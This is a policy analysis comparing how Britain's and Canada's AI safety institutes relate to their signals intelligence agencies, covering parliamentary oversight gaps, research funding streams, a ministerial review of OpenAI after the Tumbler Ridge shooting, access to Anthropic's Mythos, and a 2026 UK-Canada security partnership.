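Each organisation has someone to answer to, but in Britain the lines of oversight follow the organisations, and joint work crosses between them.

| Organisation | Parliamentary scrutiny | Specialist review |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Ordinary select committees | No dedicated reviewer |
| GCHQ, including NCSC | Intelligence and Security Committee | IPCO, for surveillance powers and the equities process |
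| MI5, including its AI centre | Intelligence and Security Committee | IPCO, for surveillance and other covert powers |
| CSE, including the Cyber Centre | National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | National Security and Intelligence Review Agency; Intelligence Commissioner |
| Canadian institute | Ordinary parliamentary committees | The same review agency, for work related to national security |

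Suppose NCSC advised AISI not to test a model that foreign governments use, because GCHQ had found a way into it. A select committee could ask AISI's director why the test never happened, but the director might be unable to answer in public. The Intelligence and Security Committee could ask GCHQ about the advice, but AISI isn't on the list of bodies it oversees. IPCO could review GCHQ's decision to keep the flaw secret but has no general power to examine AISI's choice of tests. The freedom of information exemption for GCHQ would apply to a journalist's request for the correspondence. Beaumont would have answered to one committee for this advice as AISI's director and to another after his return to GCHQ.

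The overseers are also short of resources. In its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (December 2025), the Intelligence and Security Committee complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resources and remit, though it welcomed the first signs of action.

IPCO's budget for 2025–26 was £15.31 million, about 4 per cent less than the year before. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the equities process among several duties that IPCO took on without extra money, and warns that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. If AI models uncover many more software flaws, GCHQ will have more decisions to make and IPCO will have more to check. In 2023 the then Foreign Secretary also refused to give the Commissioner certain documents, the first refusal of its kind by any public authority, and the Commissioner didn't get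 them until September 2024.

IPCO has begun to prepare for AI by defining which uses concern it, and its inspectors now have a framework for identifying them. The definition covers AI that public bodies use with their investigatory powers, so it should include a GCHQ program that searches intercepted messages but wouldn't include an ordinary AISI test of a chatbot.

The British oversight gap would be fairly easy to close. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* lets the Prime Minister and the Intelligence and Security Committee agree to extend the committee's oversight to other government work on intelligence or security. They could add AISI's joint projects with the agencies and leave the rest of the institute to the ordinary committees. Moving AISI to the Cabinet Office would not by itself bring those projects under the committee's oversight.

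Canada's law deals with the problem better on paper. Its review agency can examine everything CSE does, as well as national security or intelligence work in any other federal department. The parliamentarians' committee can also look beyond CSE, although a minister can block a review of a continuing operation if the review would harm national security. If CSE and the Canadian institute tested a model together, the same reviewers could question both. The Intelligence Commissioner has the narrower job of approving some of the minister's authorisations for CSE before they take effect.

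## Canada's division between civilian research and its signals agency

Canada's signals agency, CSE, has no formal role in the Canadian AI Safety Institute, as far as official accounts show. An outside charity manages more than half of the institute's founding budget and has funded research on bias since Britain's institute dropped the subject. But in 2026 Canada obtained a powerful cyber model through CSE, agreed to exchange sensitive AI reports with Britain through Five Eyes channels, and gave the institute money for cyber defence research. None of this shows that CSE chooses what the institute studies.

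### Who chooses the research

An office in the industry ministry leads the institute and handles policy and foreign partnerships. Other organisations manage most of the research, in two streams.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity in Toronto, runs the first. It funds projects that researchers propose themselves. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, put the government's contribution at C$27 million, or 54 per cent of the institute's founding budget of C$50 million over five years. The research council that guides the programme has members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and Canada's three national AI institutes, and CIFAR advertised three further seats. CSE isn't among the bodies Brooks named. CIFAR planned to take its first priorities from the international scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua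 Bengio.

The National Research Council, a federal research body, runs the second stream, in which the government chooses the topics. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister, describes the stream's projects as addressing "direct government priorities". Brooks gave cyber security and national security as examples. In *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024) of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, expected that the stream would "likely include classified projects".

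If CSE influences the institute's research, it most likely does so in the second stream. The institute had started 13 projects in that stream by late 2025, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). The note's examples are deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and ways to test models. These don't look like projects an intelligence agency would ask for, but the note doesn't describe all 13, and the ministry would have left out anything classified.

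CIFAR's role gives the first stream some protection from ministers as well as from CSE. Kyle could remove bias from AISI's remit because AISI was part of his own department. A Canadian minister who wanted CIFAR to make the same change would presumably have to amend its funding agreement or wait for the agreement to expire.

That protection may soon cover a smaller share of the budget. In June 2026 the government promised the institute C$50 million in its new AI strategy. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, describes the purpose as "transparent evaluations of AI models", and Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* also mentions technical research and emerging risks. If this is all new money and none of it goes to CIFAR, the charity's C$27 million would fall from 54 to 27 per cent of the total. The government would then choose the topics for most of the research, and CSE would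 have played no part in that change.

### What CSE wants from the institute

In its AI strategy, Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE) says it aims to work with the National Research Council, the institute and others who are learning to test the safety of AI models. The strategy describes no joint team, budget or committee seat, so it shows only that CSE wants a channel of influence. CSE could also advise the institute informally, since it already advises the whole federal government on cyber security.

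CSE can also shape AI research without the institute. It funds university researchers through a joint grant programme with Canada's natural sciences and engineering research council, and publishes some of its own work. Its best-known contribution is UMAP, a program that reduces complicated data to a picture in which similar items appear close together. CSE first used it to analyse malware. Since 2018 people have downloaded it more than 40 million times, and epidemiologists used it during the Covid-19 pandemic. UMAP shows that a signals agency can produce public research that is useful to civilians.

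There are still good reasons to limit CSE's influence over which topics the institute studies. CSE wants to explore how AI could support foreign cyber operations, and its plans for new computing equipment allow for research on the "vulnerabilities and exploitation" of AI systems. GCHQ faces the same conflict between fixing a weakness and using it.

The two bodies do share an interest in fake content. CSE lists disinformation and deepfakes first among AI threats, and the institute leads international research on AI-generated content jointly with Australia. This overlap does not show that CSE set the institute's agenda, though critics of AISI often infer influence from similar priorities. The Government of Canada named disinformation and election interference among the dangers when it launched the institute, and many people with no connection to intelligence worry about deepfakes.

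### Bias and alignment in the CIFAR stream

CIFAR's first two kinds of award were Catalyst grants, for ambitious projects with a high chance of failure, and Solution Networks, in which researchers work together for longer. BetaKit reported that the institute also contributed to Britain's Alignment Project through the charity. A headline beside Brooks's article mentions another set of awards, from March 2026, for "sociotechnical challenges", a term that usually covers how AI systems and people affect one another.

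| Announced | Funding | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten Catalyst grants | Misinformation; models aligned with human values; safety in real-world use |
| July 2025 | C$1 million for the Alignment Project | Alignment |
| November 2025 | Solution Network | AI-generated content in the justice system |
| November 2025 | Solution Network | Dialect bias affecting linguistic minorities |
| March 2026 | Awards of more than C$1 million | Sociotechnical challenges in AI safety |

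Research on societal harms is better protected in Canada than in Britain. CIFAR began funding the project on dialect bias nine months after Kyle told Parliament that AISI wouldn't focus on bias, and AISI's published agenda includes no comparable study. The project on the courts also deals with a harm to ordinary people that a cyber agency would have little reason to study. But this comparison covers the subjects the two institutes study, not their spending on them. The ministry's note doesn't give the value of each award or the number of Catalyst grants on each subject.

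It is harder to argue that Canada protects alignment research better. Alignment was one of three themes for the Catalyst grants, but Canada's clearest contribution went to a programme run by AISI, the institute that critics accuse of neglecting alignment. AISI also does far more alignment research itself than Canada does.

Canada's larger investment in safe AI is outside the institute. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). LawZero wants to build a new kind of AI that is trustworthy by design, research that a programme of cyber tests would miss. The sum is six times the institute's founding budget, though CityNews doesn't say how much of it is Canadian. If the money arrives, alignment research in Canada will depend much more on LawZero's success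 than on what the institute or CSE decides.

### The review of OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, including six children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT in June 2025 because of worrying conversations but hadn't told the police. The shooter got around the ban with a second account.

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) reports that Altman agreed to set up a direct contact with the federal police, review cases the company had flagged earlier, and report on its new systems for spotting dangerous users. Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine the company's model and advise his office.

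In April the minister announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). "We will get accountability," he said. The institute doesn't appear to have published the report.

"Protocols" probably means the company's procedures for banning users and alerting the police. The institute could use those to judge whether OpenAI's rules were sensible. To find out whether staff followed them, it would also need records of real cases, and Solomon didn't say it had any. The access also differed from what AISI gets when it tests a model before release. ChatGPT was already public, so anyone could test how it answered a person who talked about violence.

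The review shows that the institute can obtain private information from a leading company, at least when a minister is threatening that company with "the hammer". It also shows that Solomon can redirect the institute's work at short notice, since he chose the subject and the advice was for him. CSE plays no role in either news report, and a failure to warn the police about a local shooter is far from its usual concerns.

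### Mythos and the Cyber Centre

On 2 June 2026 Solomon confirmed that the government had access to Anthropic's Mythos through CSE's Cyber Centre. Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reports that Canada had joined Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to look for security flaws in their own systems. Anthropic was adding 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project that day.

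The Cyber Centre's access to Mythos is only weak evidence that developers trust signals agencies with models they wouldn't give to a civilian institute, because Project Glasswing is for people who have networks to defend. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* says that participants included organisations responsible for power, water and healthcare, and quotes Solomon on helping "Canada's cyber defenders" find vulnerabilities and protect government services. The Cyber Centre was the obvious choice for that job. There is also no sign that the institute asked Anthropic to let it study the model's dangers.

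The access was also fragile. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model for general use. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*. The administration lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations that their government had approved, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

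It isn't clear how far this affected the Cyber Centre. Global News' *Five Eyes issue 'call to action'* says Canada had been using Mythos 5, while BetaKit names the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. BetaKit is probably right about what Canada received on 2 June, since Anthropic unveiled Mythos 5 only days before the American order. The order named Mythos 5, so Canada may have kept the Preview. Still, Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke of "the situation we're in collectively right now with Mythos and Fable" and warned against relying too heavily on certain models.

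CSE's membership of the Five Eyes is not known to have led to an exemption from the order. Similarly, AISI was later blocked despite GCHQ's American ties.

### The October partnership with Britain

Canada and Britain agreed a "Science of AI Safety Partnership" in May 2024 and renewed it as an "AI security partnership" on 13 October 2026. Both governments published the renewed text, in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

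Despite the new name, the partnership still covers the risks of frontier models, evaluation methods and societal resilience. The two governments recommitted to cooperation between their institutes and said they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, without committing to either.

More important, the countries plan to change how they share information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The signals and cyber agencies of all five countries belong to the alliance, so CSE and GCHQ may well handle some of these reports. The governments didn't say which channels they would use or whether staff at the Canadian institute would have access to them.

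A secure channel could benefit the institute a lot. If AISI found that an unreleased model could attack power stations, it could warn Canadian colleagues without waiting until the findings were safe to publish. But the channel could also give CSE a say in who reads the findings, and an academic with a CIFAR grant and no clearance might never learn of a result that bore directly on her work.

This fits awkwardly with the openness Canada has promised. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced in June that the institute would conduct "transparent evaluations", and in July the Canadian AI Safety Institute published advice on what evaluators should tell the public. The promise would mean less if Canada's most important results came from Britain in confidence, because Canadian officials would normally have to keep them secret. The two institutes could reduce this secrecy by agreeing before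 each joint test which scores to publish.

The partnership comes closer than any other event of 2026 to giving CSE a channel into the institute's research. It is too recent to have changed any publicly visible project.

### The money for cyber defence research

On 3 December 2026 Solomon announced C$2 million for the institute to research cyber defence. Global News (2026) lists the aims as developing new defences, understanding attacks that use AI, making AI agents more secure and detecting threats earlier. Days before the announcement, an apparent attack on federal systems had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents in an online system for export controls. The government said the attackers had used AI.

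Critics who expect cyber work to crowd out other research could see this funding as a first sign of it. The amount is twice what Canada gave the Alignment Project, though only 4 per cent of the institute's founding budget. Depending on the projects the institute chooses, some of the money could also help with loss of control, since an AI agent that outsiders can't hijack may be easier for its operators to stop.

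The government had promised in its June strategy to speed up AI research for cyber defence, and the attack gave Solomon an obvious reason to act on that promise. This is enough to explain the decision without CSE. When reporters asked him whether CSE also needed more money, he didn't answer directly.

This may still bring the institute closer to CSE. Researchers who want to detect real attacks need to know what those attacks look like, and the Cyber Centre, which defends federal networks, is the best place in Canada to find out. CSE has already said it can offer partners its "classified environment" and skilled staff. If those partners help the institute choose its cyber projects as well as carry them out, CSE will gain influence over the research without anyone having planned it.

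### Whether distance costs the institute access

Canada may have made a trade in which the institute keeps its freedom to choose topics but gets fewer models and less testing capacity than AISI. That freedom is plausible for the CIFAR stream. Whether the institute is more limited than AISI in models and testing depends on how much access it has, and there is little public information about that.

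The institute has an agreement on safety research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Neither its website nor the ministry's 2025 note mentions an agreement to test unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, though it could have a private one. Most of the testing the institute describes is joint work. In one exercise led by Singapore and Britain, Canada contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, which could reveal weaknesses that an English test would miss. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) also describes an agreement to exchange testing methods and tools with Korea's institute.

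The institute probably has less access and capacity than AISI, but its smaller budget is a simpler explanation than its distance from CSE. Its founding budget averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's £66 million after conversion. It also started a year later. Even if the C$50 million in the 2026 strategy is new money spread over five years, the institute would have less than a fifth of AISI's annual funding. A developer choosing where to send an unreleased model would have good reason to prefer the larger team, regardless of either institute's ties to intelligence agencies.

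Separation from the signals agency could also leave the institute less informed about what attackers are doing, which would matter most for the cyber projects and hardly at all for a study of dialect bias.

In November 2026 Canada and five other countries signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, though it isn't clear how anyone will enforce this. What the companies do next may soon provide a better test of the trade. If they give the institute unreleased models under the declaration while it stays separate from CSE, the case for a trade will look weak. If they refuse the institute but accept the Cyber Centre for the same kind of tests, the case will look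 much stronger.

### Whether anyone has accused CSE

No published critic appears to have accused CSE of steering the institute's research, though a less prominent source may have done so. So far, the charge is mostly carried over from the British argument about GCHQ.

Da Mota and Cass-Beggs come closest to criticizing CSE in their remark about classified projects, but they don't blame it for anything. Their main worry was that the institute might not concentrate on the most severe global risks, including loss of control and the misuse of advanced systems, which is almost the opposite of the complaint about societal harms in Britain. CIFAR's range of smaller projects on misinformation, courts and dialects may not have reassured them. They also asked for research on governance, such as who should decide when a company may build a dangerous system.

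The 13 government-directed projects are the best starting point for a case against CSE. The ministry could publish which department asked for each project and who advised on it, leaving out classified details, and this would show whether CSE was named in any of them.
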